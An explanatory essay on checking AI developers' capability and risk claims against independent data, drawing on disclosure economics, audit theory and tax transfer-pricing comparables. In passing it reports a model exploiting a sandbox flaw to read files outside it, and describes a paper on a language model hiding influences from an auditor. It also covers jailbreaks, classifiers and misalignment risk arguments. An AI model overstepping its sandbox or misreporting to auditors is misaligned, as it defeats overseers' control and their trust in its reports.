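# Checking AI developers' capability and risk claims against independent data

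## What AI developers claim and what a claim can be checked against

The companies that build the most capable AI models also publish most of the evidence about them. A developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic trains a model, tests it, decides whether to release it, and then publishes documents reporting how well it performs and how much danger it poses. Customers, investors and governments rely on those documents, and few of them could repeat the work. Checking a developer's claims means comparing them with reference data, meaning relevant measurements that the developer neither produced nor selected. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that outsiders examine AI systems less rigorously than they examine consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

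### Tests and the documents that report them

Most claims begin with a test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so people can run it on many models and compare the scores. A dangerous-capability test covers something that could do serious harm, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. It may have the same form as a benchmark, or it may be a trial with human experts. High benchmark scores help a developer sell its model, but a high score on a dangerous-capability test can commit the developer to extra safeguards.

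A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September. Anthropic released a successor, version 5.2, in November. The two names refer to one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable, for the general public, blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, for customers Anthropic has vetted, blocks fewer of them. The card is more than 200 pages long and covers topics ranging from programming benchmarks to weapons-related tests. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests. The figures for competitors' models come mostly from the competitors' publications or public leaderboards, but Anthropic chose which ones to include.

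A risk report is a developer's periodic written argument about how much risk its models pose. It covers the developer's whole range of models, while a system card covers a single release. Anthropic published its latest risk report in August 2026, describing its models as of 15 July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gives the report's length as 186 pages. Between risk reports, each new system card explains whether the new model changes the assessment.

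### Measurements and arguments

A capability claim is a developer's statement of how well a model performs at some kind of task, usually with a score. The September card, for example, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Human experts averaged 0.221. Anyone with the same questions and model could check this measurement by running the test again.

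It is harder to tell what the number means for safety. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets capability thresholds, which are levels at which it requires further safeguards. Two of them cover chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons, and the higher one if it could replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop new weapons.

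For the lower threshold, Anthropic publishes the score at which it considers each test result notable. On the virology questions, that score is the experts' average, and Mythos 5.1 and the two earlier models it was compared with all scored more than twice as high. On two longer tasks, which involve designing the steps for acquiring a pathogen, the notable score is 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. In another test, it had to design DNA fragments that would evade screening at gene-synthesis companies. It met all the criteria for only one pathogen out of ten, well short of the notable score, but Anthropic doubts that this test tracks real biological success and intends to drop it. From these mixed results, the company concluded that the model may have crossed the lower threshold, and it treats the model as if it had.

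No score determines whether a model reaches the higher threshold. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short because it has few original ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. The expert ratings behind this judgement vary widely. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how much the model helped, two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, agreed with the corresponding decision on version 5.2 but complained that Anthropic had not explained what higher result would have changed it, and called such assessments "a function of vibes" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). His complaint seems fair for the higher threshold but less so for the lower one, where readers can compare each score with a published reference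 value.

Claims about safeguards mix measurement and argument. One common safeguard is a classifier, a second program that scans conversations and blocks dangerous ones. The share of harmful requests that a classifier blocks is a measurement. A jailbreak is a way of getting past the safeguards, and Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical one in Fable 5.1. That statement reports the result of a search, so its value depends on how hard people searched. Claims about a safeguard also depend on whether it was switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report. An outsider testing the public product would have found the classifiers running and could not have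 learned from that test that they were off for the contractors.

A risk claim is a statement of how likely or how severe the harm from a model is, given its capabilities and safeguards. Nobody can measure the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened, so the developer has to argue for its estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents such an argument about misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, as eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice is very unlikely. This claim rests on four narrower ones, including an appeal to experience with earlier models. Another of the eight is that the company has considered the relevant threats well enough.

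Test results are premises in this argument. They could all be correct and the conclusion still wrong, for instance because nobody thought of how the harm would happen. The conclusion can also change without any score crossing a threshold. In the September card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low", saying that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

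A reviewer can accept a developer's risk claim but doubt the capability claim that accompanies it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety documents, did this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

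### Reasons to overstate and reasons to understate

Capability helps sell a model, so developers have a reason to overstate it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the new version to customers, lists feats such as the solution of two open problems in the physics of black holes and the completion of "otherwise-infeasible software migrations", and later gives the price of the service. Physicists can examine a solution to a physics problem, but outsiders can't repeat a software migration that was done inside the company and reported without a score or test.

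The thresholds also give developers a motive to understate what their models can do. Because Anthropic treats its models as past the lower biological threshold, it runs classifiers in real time, controls who may have exemptions from them, pays people who find jailbreaks, and guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. These measures cost money, and some annoy customers. Anthropic says the classifiers for Fable 5.1 block some harmless requests too. A developer could avoid part of this burden by reporting that its model is weaker than it is.

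A developer can understate or overstate a model's capabilities without reporting a false number. A team that gives up early on a dangerous-capability test, or allows the model one try where a determined user would make ten, will truthfully report a low score. The same team can allow many tries on a benchmark and truthfully report a high score. A motive to misreport doesn't prove that a developer acted on it, and Anthropic's conduct on biology is some evidence against the suspicion. Without waiting for certainty, Anthropic assumed that its models had crossed the lower threshold. It also restricted access to some advanced biology capabilities in Mythos 5.1, even though it judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold.

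One company can have both motives at the same time. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and one of the thresholds in its safety policy concerns the pace of its research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy as saying that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the cause. Investors may well see a promise of growth in the same acceleration that counts as a warning under the safety policy.

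In early November Anthropic amended its prospectus, the document that describes a company to buyers of its shares, to state that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November the company amended the prospectus again and declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) compared the two documents in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and concluded that they can both be true, since the card covers a single model and the prospectus covers where the company's research is heading. The word "expects" in the policy allows that reading. Still, a customer who read only the card and an investor who read only the prospectus would have formed quite different impressions of the company.

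Securities law requires a company to list its risks in its prospectus, so a prospectus is not pure salesmanship either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company played the danger down in the same filing, with only a brief mention of existential risk. The two accounts are compatible, because a gravely worded warning can still take up very little of a long document.

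### Why honest results differ

If an outsider tests a model and gets a lower score than the developer did, there are some innocent explanations to consider before suspecting misreporting.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. For example, refusals would have lowered Mythos 5.1's scores on several of the biology tests, so Anthropic took some of those scores from an earlier version of the model without the safeguards.

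Another is the test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, software, number of tries and computing budget used in a test. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test, the scores of two older models changed. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic regards these shifts as too small to matter for its safety judgement. That is reasonable because both models score far above the experts' 0.221, but the shifts matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know which model is better.

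Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score on that test. A quiz posted online in 2025 could easily be in Mythos 5.1's training data, since Anthropic gathered part of that data from the public internet and the model's knowledge extends to June 2026.

A gap counts as a discrepancy only when it is larger than known error and known differences can explain. On the virology test, a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between a developer's score and an outsider's would not count, because a change of software alone can produce it.

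### Four ways to check a claim

The most direct check is to repeat the developer's test. An outsider needs the questions, the setup and the same version of the model, and that version can be hard to get. Anthropic does not sell the version without safeguards that produced several of its biology scores, so only evaluators who receive it from the company can try to reproduce those scores. A successful repetition is good evidence that the developer ran and scored the test properly, but it does not rule out contamination, which would inflate both results.

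An evaluator can instead run a different test. If the questions are new and private, no model has trained on them. New tasks can also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. For example, one of Anthropic's outside testers caught Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in its sandbox, the closed test environment, to read files outside it. But results from a different test are harder to interpret. If a model does well on the developer's test and badly on the evaluator's, contamination may have raised its score on the first, or the second may be harder.

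Some claims are about what the company did, and testing the model cannot verify them. To establish whether the classifiers ran on the contractors' chats, or whether a team left out unwelcome results, somebody has to inspect the developer's own records. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and would let them interview staff. They grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. The lowest level corresponds to the best current practice. An audit at the highest level could rule out material deception, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

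Even when a developer gives an evaluator access to internal data, the public may see little of what the evaluator found. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outside readers have METR's conclusions and its description of what was redacted, but they must trust METR about what that evidence shows.

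The remaining way, which requires the least access, is to compare the claim with results for similar models. If a developer reports a poor score for its new model on a hazardous task, but outsiders find that four rival models of about the same date and general ability all do well, a regulator has a reason to ask for an explanation. The developer's claim could still be correct, since its model may really be weaker in that field. A score far above those of similar models would also call for an explanation. The comparison must include other developers' models. Much of the reassurance in the September card is that Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5, another Anthropic model that Anthropic had assessed.

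Tax authorities have made comparisons like this for decades. When one subsidiary of a multinational sells goods to another, the company controls both sides of the sale and can set the price, called a transfer price, to move profit to whichever country taxes it least. To test that price, the authority looks for comparables, which are deals between independent firms that are similar enough to show what to expect. It corrects their results for known differences (a comparability adjustment) and arrives at an arm's length range, the span of prices or profits that independent firms obtain in comparable deals. A company whose figure falls outside the range has to justify it or pay more tax. For AI, the developer's claim corresponds to the transfer price, and outsiders' measurements of other developers' models correspond to the independent firms' results. Comparability is hard to settle in both settings,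 and companies and tax authorities can argue for years about which firms are really comparable.

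## When a report from an interested party can be believed

A company that reports a transfer price to a tax authority knows far more about its own business than the authority does, and it gains if the authority believes the wrong figure. An AI developer reporting on its own model is in much the same position. Economists have studied such reports since the 1970s, mostly those from sellers, borrowers and regulated monopolies, and have worked out when a reader can trust them.

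### Four kinds of misstatement

A false report is a statement the developer knows to be untrue, such as a reported score of 80 for a model that scored 70. In selective reporting, every published statement is true, but the developer leaves out results that would change a reader's mind. In a favourable choice of method, the developer picks a test setup or scoring rule because it gives a welcome result. An honest error is a mistake the developer would correct if it knew about it, such as a bug in the scoring code.

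A favourable method, selective reporting, a false report and an honest error can be hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose a developer runs a benchmark ten times and the scores scatter around 70 with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten will on average be about 73. If the developer publishes 73 and says it is the best of ten, it has chosen a favourable method, but readers can allow for that. If it publishes 73 without mentioning the other nine runs, it is reporting selectively, and if it calls 73 the average, the report is false. If the person writing the report didn't know about the other runs, it is an honest error. An outsider who repeats the test and gets 70 finds the same 3-point gap in every case, and needs the developer's records to find out what caused it.

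*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents a case on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. An undisclosed policy let a few preferred companies test many variants of a model in private and release only the best performer. The variants were different models, so part of the winner's lead may have been real. The rest was luck, and readers can't estimate how much of the lead that accounts for without knowing how many variants the company tried.

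Training on the test questions is harder to classify. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats doing so deliberately as a form of election rigging, with the datasets as voters and the models as candidates. The resulting score is an accurate count of correct answers, but a developer that knows how the model got it and still presents it as proof of general mathematical skill is making a false claim. If the questions slipped into the training data unnoticed among other web pages, the same claim is an honest error. Outsiders can seldom tell which happened, because the leading closed-source developers keep their training data secret.

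A report can create legal liability even if every sentence in it is true. As *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out, companies may be liable for misleading half-truths in their US securities filings as well as for material misstatements.

### When silence counts as bad news

Rational buyers can sometimes defeat selective reporting. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained why with the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie about it. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. So any seller with apples in the box does best to state the exact number. The argument holds even for a monopolist who deals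 with the buyers only once.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has N pieces of data and can hide any of them but not falsify them. In one variant, the buyer can take in only some of the data, and the salesman shows the most favourable pieces. The buyer still isn't fooled, because he knows how many pieces are missing and assumes that each is no better than the worst one he has seen. Reporting only the best of ten runs would therefore do little harm if readers knew there had been ten. Milgrom suggested modelling concealment by making N impossible to verify, but did not explore that case, which is the usual one in AI.

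These results depend on several premises, one of which is that readers can check the seller's claims with little or no effort or expense. A benchmark score for a model on public sale comes fairly close to meeting this premise, at least when the questions and test setup are also public. A statement about safeguards inside the company does not meet it. Brundage and colleagues argue that verifying developers' safety claims takes deep access to non-public information.

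Readers must also know that the seller has the information. The apple seller has counted his apples, but outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run. Suppose scores on a test spread evenly from 0 to 1, and readers think there is an even chance that the developer ran it. A developer that did not run it has an expected score of 1/2. A developer that ran it and is hiding the result must have scored below x, the value that readers assign to silence. Weighing the two possibilities gives

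x = (1/4 + x²/4) / (1/2 + x/2),

which simplifies to x² + 2x − 1 = 0, so x is about 0.41. Every developer that scored below 0.41 does better to stay silent. If readers knew that everyone had run the test, they would treat silence as a zero and nobody would gain from it. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a dangerous-capability test, where the developer would rather hide a high score. A regulator could therefore achieve a good deal just by requiring developers to run certain tests, since readers would then know that a result exists.

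Disclosure must also have few downsides, and Grossman warned that his theorem fails where it doesn't. Details of how a model performed at designing pathogens could help an attacker, so a developer has an innocent reason to withhold them. Readers of METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic therefore can't assume the worst about each redaction.

Finally, buyers need to know what to ask. Few outsiders would have thought to ask Anthropic whether its bioweapon classifiers were running on contractors' chats. Grossman thought a broad legal duty to disclose might help when buyers don't know what to ask, but he expected companies that fear lawsuits to disclose so much that readers couldn't pick out what mattered. His concern has some basis, since one risk report is 186 pages long.

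Evidence from other markets suggests that buyers are less suspicious than the theory requires. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) cites research finding that where nutrition labels are voluntary, makers of good products disclose and makers of bad ones often do not. Compulsory labels change what people buy, which would be unlikely if shoppers already assumed the worst about unlabelled food.

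Grossman proposed that when buyers cannot check quality, sellers offer a warranty tied to an event everyone can observe. A lawyer, for example, might charge much less if the case is lost. An AI developer could similarly promise a refund if a software migration fails, but it could not credibly promise compensation for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

### Inspecting only some reports

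Inspection costs money, so a regulator has to choose which reports to check. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a contract between two people, one of whom has an uncertain income. The other can observe that income only through an audit, which the person with the income pays for. Without an audit, the payment cannot depend on the reported income, because the person reporting would always name the figure that let him pay least. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract sets a fixed payment and requires an audit only when income is too low to cover it. A bond works the same way, since the firm pays a fixed sum and goes through a costly audit only if it defaults.

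For AI, this means checking the reports that reduce the developer's obligations. A developer that declares its model past a capability threshold takes on expensive safeguards, so a safety regulator has little reason to doubt it. The regulator should inspect when a developer says its model falls short of the threshold. An authority that protects investors would worry more about exaggerated capability. In November 2026, the safety regulator would have looked first at Anthropic's system card, which put Mythos 5.2 below the research-acceleration threshold, and the investors' authority would have looked first at the prospectus.

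Townsend also showed that random audits can do better than a fixed rule, because the threat of an audit keeps people honest with fewer audits. He gave bank and tax audits as examples. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) develops the idea by letting the authority set a separate audit probability for each possible report.

Using a report to decide what to audit gives the reporter a reason to leave things out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines a setup in which a language model reports how strongly various factors influenced its decision, and an auditor spends more effort on the factors the model rates as important. A model that reports no influences escapes this scrutiny altogether. Rewarding the model for each factor it names instead encourages it to claim influence for factors that had none. The proposed fix is to give every factor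 a minimum chance of being audited, whatever the report says. Although the paper concerns language models, a regulator that investigates only the dangers developers mention gives them the same reason to mention none.

The regulator also has to keep auditing. In the general model of audits and fines in *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026), reports are truthful only if the regulator commits to an audit frequency in advance and can collect its fines. That commitment is hard to keep once companies report honestly, because audits then find nothing and look like a waste of money.

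### How large a fine must be

Suppose a false report gains a company G. With probability p the regulator detects it, takes back the gain and imposes a fine F. The company's expected profit from lying is (1 − p)G − pF, so honesty pays when

F > G(1 − p)/p.

If the company keeps its gain even when caught, the fine has to be larger and must exceed G/p. That may be the realistic case for a developer whose exaggerated score won it customers or a head start on its rivals. With G at $100 million, the fine must exceed these amounts:

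| Chance of detection | Regulator takes back the gain | Company keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $1,900 million | $2,000 million |
| 0.2 | $400 million | $500 million |
| 0.5 | $100 million | $200 million |
| 0.8 | $25 million | $125 million |

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses the same calculation for AI agents that report to an overseer, and adds the cost of preparing each report. Its payoffs imply that a smaller fine is enough when a false report costs more to prepare than a true one, although the printed condition has the wrong sign.

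The formula puts no limit on the fine, but a company cannot pay more than it has, and the law may set a cap. If the cap were $50 million, a regulator that also took back the $100 million gain would need to detect more than two-thirds of false reports to deter them. The formula also assumes that honest companies never pay fines, but imperfect data will sometimes flag a true claim as false.

Better reference data raise p, the chance of catching an overstatement. Suppose a developer overstates a score by 6 points and the regulator has an independent estimate with a standard error of 3 points. If the regulator acts only on gaps of more than two standard errors, it will catch this overstatement half the time. If a larger test cuts the standard error to 2 points, the regulator can act on any gap above 4 points and will catch the overstatement about 84% of the time, assuming normally distributed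 errors. The fine needed to deter the developer then falls from $100 million to about $19 million. The developer may also respond by exaggerating less, which is an improvement too.

However, a gap between a company's report and independent data does not prove that anyone lied. If the company can plausibly blame its choice of method or an honest error, the chance of a fine is well below the chance that the regulator notices the gap. Risk claims are even harder to check, because no outside measurement can show that a developer understated the chance of a catastrophe.

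### Passing without a false report

A developer may also satisfy a regulator by tailoring its product to the test. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) models AI companies that know whether they comply with a rule and a regulator that sees only their systems' outputs on a limited sample. A company pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on its test results. The regulator wants terms under which companies expect a profit if they comply and a loss if they don't, so that those breaking the rule stay out.

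Singh and colleagues proved that such terms exist only if the set of failing results is closed and convex. Convexity means that any random mixture of failing systems must also fail. Checklists usually break this condition. If a rule demands at least 70 points on each of two tests, a model that scores 60 and 90 fails, and so does one that scores 90 and 60. But a company that sends half of its users' requests to each model averages 75 on both tests and passes, without improving either model or saying anything false. The regulator can tighten the rule until mixtures fail too, but it will then shut out some companies that do comply. It could also test each model separately if it had access to them, but the regulator in this analysis does not.

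### Judging one firm by its peers

Regulators of local monopolies have a related problem. A water company that may charge whatever covers its costs has little reason to cut them. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms. A firm then keeps whatever it saves, and in equilibrium each firm cuts its costs to the efficient level. The method also works for firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. Shleifer's example was Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, which paid hospitals by type of diagnosis.

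The same idea helps with judging claims, because a firm cannot change readers' expectations of it if they are based on other firms' results. The firms must have something in common for this to work. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* analyses the case where their private information is correlated, so the regulator can learn something about one firm from another's report.

Collusion defeats the method, because the yardstick rises if every firm keeps its costs high. AI developers could produce a similar result without any agreement, since each may prefer a low score on a dangerous-capability test. If they all stop elicitation early, their low scores will seem to confirm one another. Measurements by outsiders avoid this problem if the outsiders try harder than the developers to elicit the capability.

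The other weakness is that the regulator can't see some differences. *Hospital Reimbursement in the Presence of Cherry Picking and Upcoding* describes how hospitals can profit when they receive the average cost for each diagnosis but some patients within a diagnosis are cheaper to treat than others. They can choose the cheaper patients (cherry-picking) or record patients under a better-paid diagnosis (upcoding).

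AI models of similar general ability also differ in particular fields. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, modelled developers that divide their investment among several capabilities to win head-to-head comparisons. Developers that are equally good at turning investment into each capability can end up with similar models, while those with different strengths may specialise. They also found that the top ranks grew more crowded in data from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Developers improved most in the categories where they lagged, but kept their particular strengths.

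Developers tend to catch up with their rivals, so a long-lasting gap is more suspicious in fields where they compete for customers, such as programming. A gap in designing pathogens is less suspicious because a developer has little to gain from closing it. A developer whose model scores far below its rivals on virology may therefore be telling the truth.

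## How tax authorities test a reported price against comparables

A multinational can save tax through its transfer prices. Suppose a group makes a machine in a country that taxes profits at 30% and sells it through its own distributor in a country that taxes them at 10%. The factory spends $70 on making the machine, the distributor spends $10 on selling it, and the customer pays $100. The group earns $20 before tax, whatever transfer price the factory charges the distributor. At a transfer price of $88, the factory earns $18, the distributor earns $2, and the group pays $5.60 in tax. At $75, the factory earns $5, the distributor earns $15, and the tax falls to $3. Each dollar cut from the transfer price moves a dollar of profit to the low-tax country and saves the group 20 cents in tax.

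Import duties change the sum. If the distributor's country charges a duty of 5%, each dollar off the price also saves 5 cents of duty, or 4.5 cents after tax. Bernard, Jensen and Schott (2006), in *Transfer Pricing by U.S.-Based Multinational Firms*, derive the general formula. If h is the tax rate in the factory's country, f the rate in the distributor's country and d the duty, a one-dollar cut in the price saves

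h − f + d(1 − f).

Their model also includes a penalty that grows with the square of the revenue the company underreports. The first dollar of underreporting adds almost no penalty, so the company underprices at least slightly whenever the formula is positive. It keeps lowering the price until the penalty for one more dollar would equal the saving. If the factory is in the low-tax country instead, the group would like a high transfer price, but a higher price also raises the duty.

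### Evidence that companies shift prices

To see whether companies price this way, Bernard and colleagues used customs records of US export shipments from 1993 to 2000. The records list the exporter, product, quantity, value, date, destination and means of transport, and whether the buyer was a related party, meaning one firm owned at least 10% of the other. For each related-party sale, the economists looked for the same exporter's sales of the same product to independent customers in the same country, in the same month and by the same means of transport. They found matches for roughly 4 million of more than 15 million related-party shipments.

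Independent customers typically paid about 54% more than related ones. The average gap was 0.43 in natural logarithms, which the paper describes as 43%. The result depended heavily on how strict the match was. When the economists compared each sale with those of all US exporters of the product, the log gap rose to 1.13, and when they also ignored the means of transport, it rose to 1.92. The loosest comparison therefore included a good deal of ordinary variation between sellers and shipments that had nothing to do with whether the buyer was related or independent.

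Bernard and colleagues point out that even the strict comparison doesn't prove that companies did anything improper. One product category can cover goods of different quality. An independent customer may want a guarantee that a subsidiary doesn't need, and a subsidiary resembles a customer on a long-term contract, who could expect a discount. The way the gap varied with tax is better evidence. For each percentage point by which the destination's tax rate was lower, the price to independent customers rose by about 0.6% relative to the price to related ones. Between Mexico, with a top rate of 35%, and Chile, with 15%, the difference was about 11%. There is no obvious reason for guarantees and discounts to vary with tax rates. Other features of a country might, but the pattern remained when the economists controlled for national income per person.

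The gap was also much smaller for commodities, at 0.09, than for differentiated goods such as machinery, at 0.67. A company selling a standard commodity can't easily defend a price far from the market's. Tax probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since makers of distinctive goods can also charge outsiders a bigger mark-up. Still, the pattern is awkward for tax authorities, because good comparables are easiest to find for the goods with the smallest gaps.

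The cost to governments is much less certain. Bernard and colleagues estimate that the US Treasury lost about $5.5 billion in 2004, but they call the estimate crude. About $4.8 billion of it comes from imports, which they did not study. They assumed that import prices respond to tax the same way export prices do.

Overesch (2006), in *Transfer Pricing of Intrafirm Sales as a Profit Shifting Channel*, studied a panel of German firms and found that balance-sheet items reflecting sales within a group fell as the local tax rate rose. He concluded that companies were shifting profits through the prices of these sales despite tax audits.

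### The arm's length principle

Many countries respond by taxing each subsidiary as if it were a separate firm dealing with unrelated companies. The *Transfer Pricing Guidelines* of the OECD (2022), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, explain this arm's length principle. The authoritative wording is in Article 9 of the OECD's model tax treaty. Under that article, if two associated companies deal on terms that independent companies would not have agreed, and one of them earns less profit as a result, its country may tax it on the profit it would otherwise have made.

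The United States applies the same standard through Treasury Regulation 1.482-1, *Allocation of income and deductions among taxpayers* (eCFR). The test is what independent firms would have earned from "the same transaction under the same circumstances". Since identical transactions are rare, the authority normally has to use similar ones.

A tax authority can correct a price without showing that the company meant to avoid tax. The US regulation covers mistakes as well as deliberate shifting, and the OECD warns authorities against assuming manipulation, because a company may struggle to find the right price where no market exists. Local managers may also bargain hard with one another because they want good results for their own subsidiaries. The authority has to show only what the price should have been, not why the reported price was wrong. With an AI developer's test score, the reason for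 an error is hard to establish.

Critics object that a multinational's subsidiaries may save money by working together and that they make deals independent firms never would, so there may be no comparable transactions. One alternative is to add up the group's worldwide profit and divide it among countries by a formula based on, for example, sales, assets and payroll. The OECD rejects this approach mainly because every major country would have to agree on the formula, and each would favour the one that brought it the most revenue. Without agreement, some profits would be taxed twice and others not at all. This is a strong practical objection to using a formula, but tax authorities may still have no comparables for some deals.

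### What each party does, owns and risks

The work has two steps, according to the United Nations' *Comparability Analysis* (2023). The authority first has to understand the deal between the related companies and the part each one plays, and only then compares it with deals between independent firms. For both steps, the OECD lists five comparability factors:

- the terms of the contract, such as volumes, payment dates and warranties
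- the functions each party performs, with the assets it uses and the risks it takes
- the characteristics of the goods or services
- the economic circumstances, such as the country, the amount of competition and whether the sale is wholesale or retail
- the business strategies of the parties, such as selling cheaply for a while to enter a new market.

The US list differs slightly. It counts risk as a separate factor, and the US has a special rule for strategies to gain market share. A company that blames low profits on such a strategy must show that it planned the strategy in advance and that an independent firm had done something comparable.

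Tax authorities study each company's functions, assets and risks, which specialists call a functional analysis, because independent firms expect to be paid for all three. A distributor that only passes on orders should earn less than one that advertises the product, holds stock and bears the loss if it doesn't sell.

A contract between related companies is weak evidence of who bears a risk, because the same owner controls both. The eCFR gives the example of a distributor that must buy 20,000 appliances a year from its parent at $10 each. For three years it sells only half of them, at $11, and in the fourth it sells all its remaining stock at $25. If the distributor had enough money to survive the first three years, the authority accepts that it bore the risk. If it had only $100,000 in capital, it could not have paid for the unsold stock, and the parent kept it in business by extending credit.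 The authority then treats the parent as having borne the risk, regardless of the contract. It also disregards any change the companies make to who bears a risk after the outcome is known.

After describing the deal, the authority chooses which company to test. It normally picks the simpler one, which owns no valuable patents or brands and so resembles independent firms whose results are available. If the factory in the earlier example owns the patents on its machine, the authority will test the distributor. Nobody then has to value the patents, because the factory keeps whatever profit is left after the distributor has earned what independent distributors earn.

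### Five ways to compare

The OECD recognises five standard methods, which differ in what they compare. The last column of this table shows each method applied to the machine that costs $70 to make and sells for $100, using invented results for the independent firms.

| Method | What the authority compares | Transfer price for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable uncontrolled price | The price itself | Independent firms pay $85 for the same machine, so $85 |
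| Resale price | The distributor's gross margin, before its own running costs | Independent distributors keep 16% of the resale price, so $84 |
| Cost plus | The factory's mark-up on its production costs | Independent factories add 20% to costs, so $84 |
| Transactional net margin | One company's net profit, after running costs | Independent distributors earn 4% of sales after $10 of costs, so $86 |
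| Profit split | The division of the combined profit | Independent firms would give the factory $15 of the $20, so $85 |

The profit split suits cases where both companies contribute something valuable that no independent firm has, so neither is simple enough to test alone. The net margin approach is called the comparable profits method in US regulations.

The OECD tells companies and authorities to choose the most appropriate method for the case, and prefers a comparison of prices when it is as reliable as the alternatives. The US rule requires whichever method gives the most reliable result, with no fixed order of preference. Reliability depends chiefly on how similar the comparables are and how good the data and assumptions are. Reliable price data are often missing, so an authority may have to look at profits instead.

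An authority needs much closer matches to compare prices than to compare net profits. To test the price of unbranded Colombian coffee beans, it ideally needs another sale of similar Colombian beans, in a similar quantity, at about the same time and at the same stage of distribution. Brazilian beans might sell for a different price, and the authority would have to adjust for that. But a firm that distributes Brazilian beans may well earn the same net profit as a percentage of sales as one that distributes Colombian beans, because the difference in the price it charges largely matches the difference in the price it pays.

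Some differences in what companies do affect net profit less than gross profit. Suppose one distributor advertises heavily and another does not. The advertiser needs a larger gross margin but spends much of the extra on advertising, so the two may end up with similar net profits. For this reason, the eCFR's *Comparable profits method* allows products and functions to be less similar than the methods that compare gross margins do.

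But net profit is sensitive to things that barely affect a price. A badly run distributor may pay the market price for its coffee and still lose money. Net profit also depends on the age of a company's equipment and on whether the business is new or established. An authority that compares net profits instead of prices has many more possible comparables, but it also has to consider whether the companies are equally well managed.

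### Finding, rejecting and adjusting comparables

*Transfer pricing operational guidance*, from the British tax authority HMRC, reproduces the OECD's nine-step search process and describes it as good practice but not compulsory. The searcher decides which years to cover, studies the company's circumstances and then the deal itself, and looks for internal comparables, which are similar deals the company has made with independent firms. If none is good enough, the searcher turns to outside sources. The searcher then chooses a method, sets the criteria a comparable must meet, adjusts the results where necessary and works out the arm's length figure.

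Most companies considered as comparables may be unsuitable. In one US example, an authority identifies 50 independent manufacturers in the same industry, but only 20 need similar investment and technical knowledge. The authority drops five more because the data on them are limited and don't separate the relevant business from the firms' other activities, which leaves 15. US regulations in the eCFR do not allow using the industry's average profit without adjustment.

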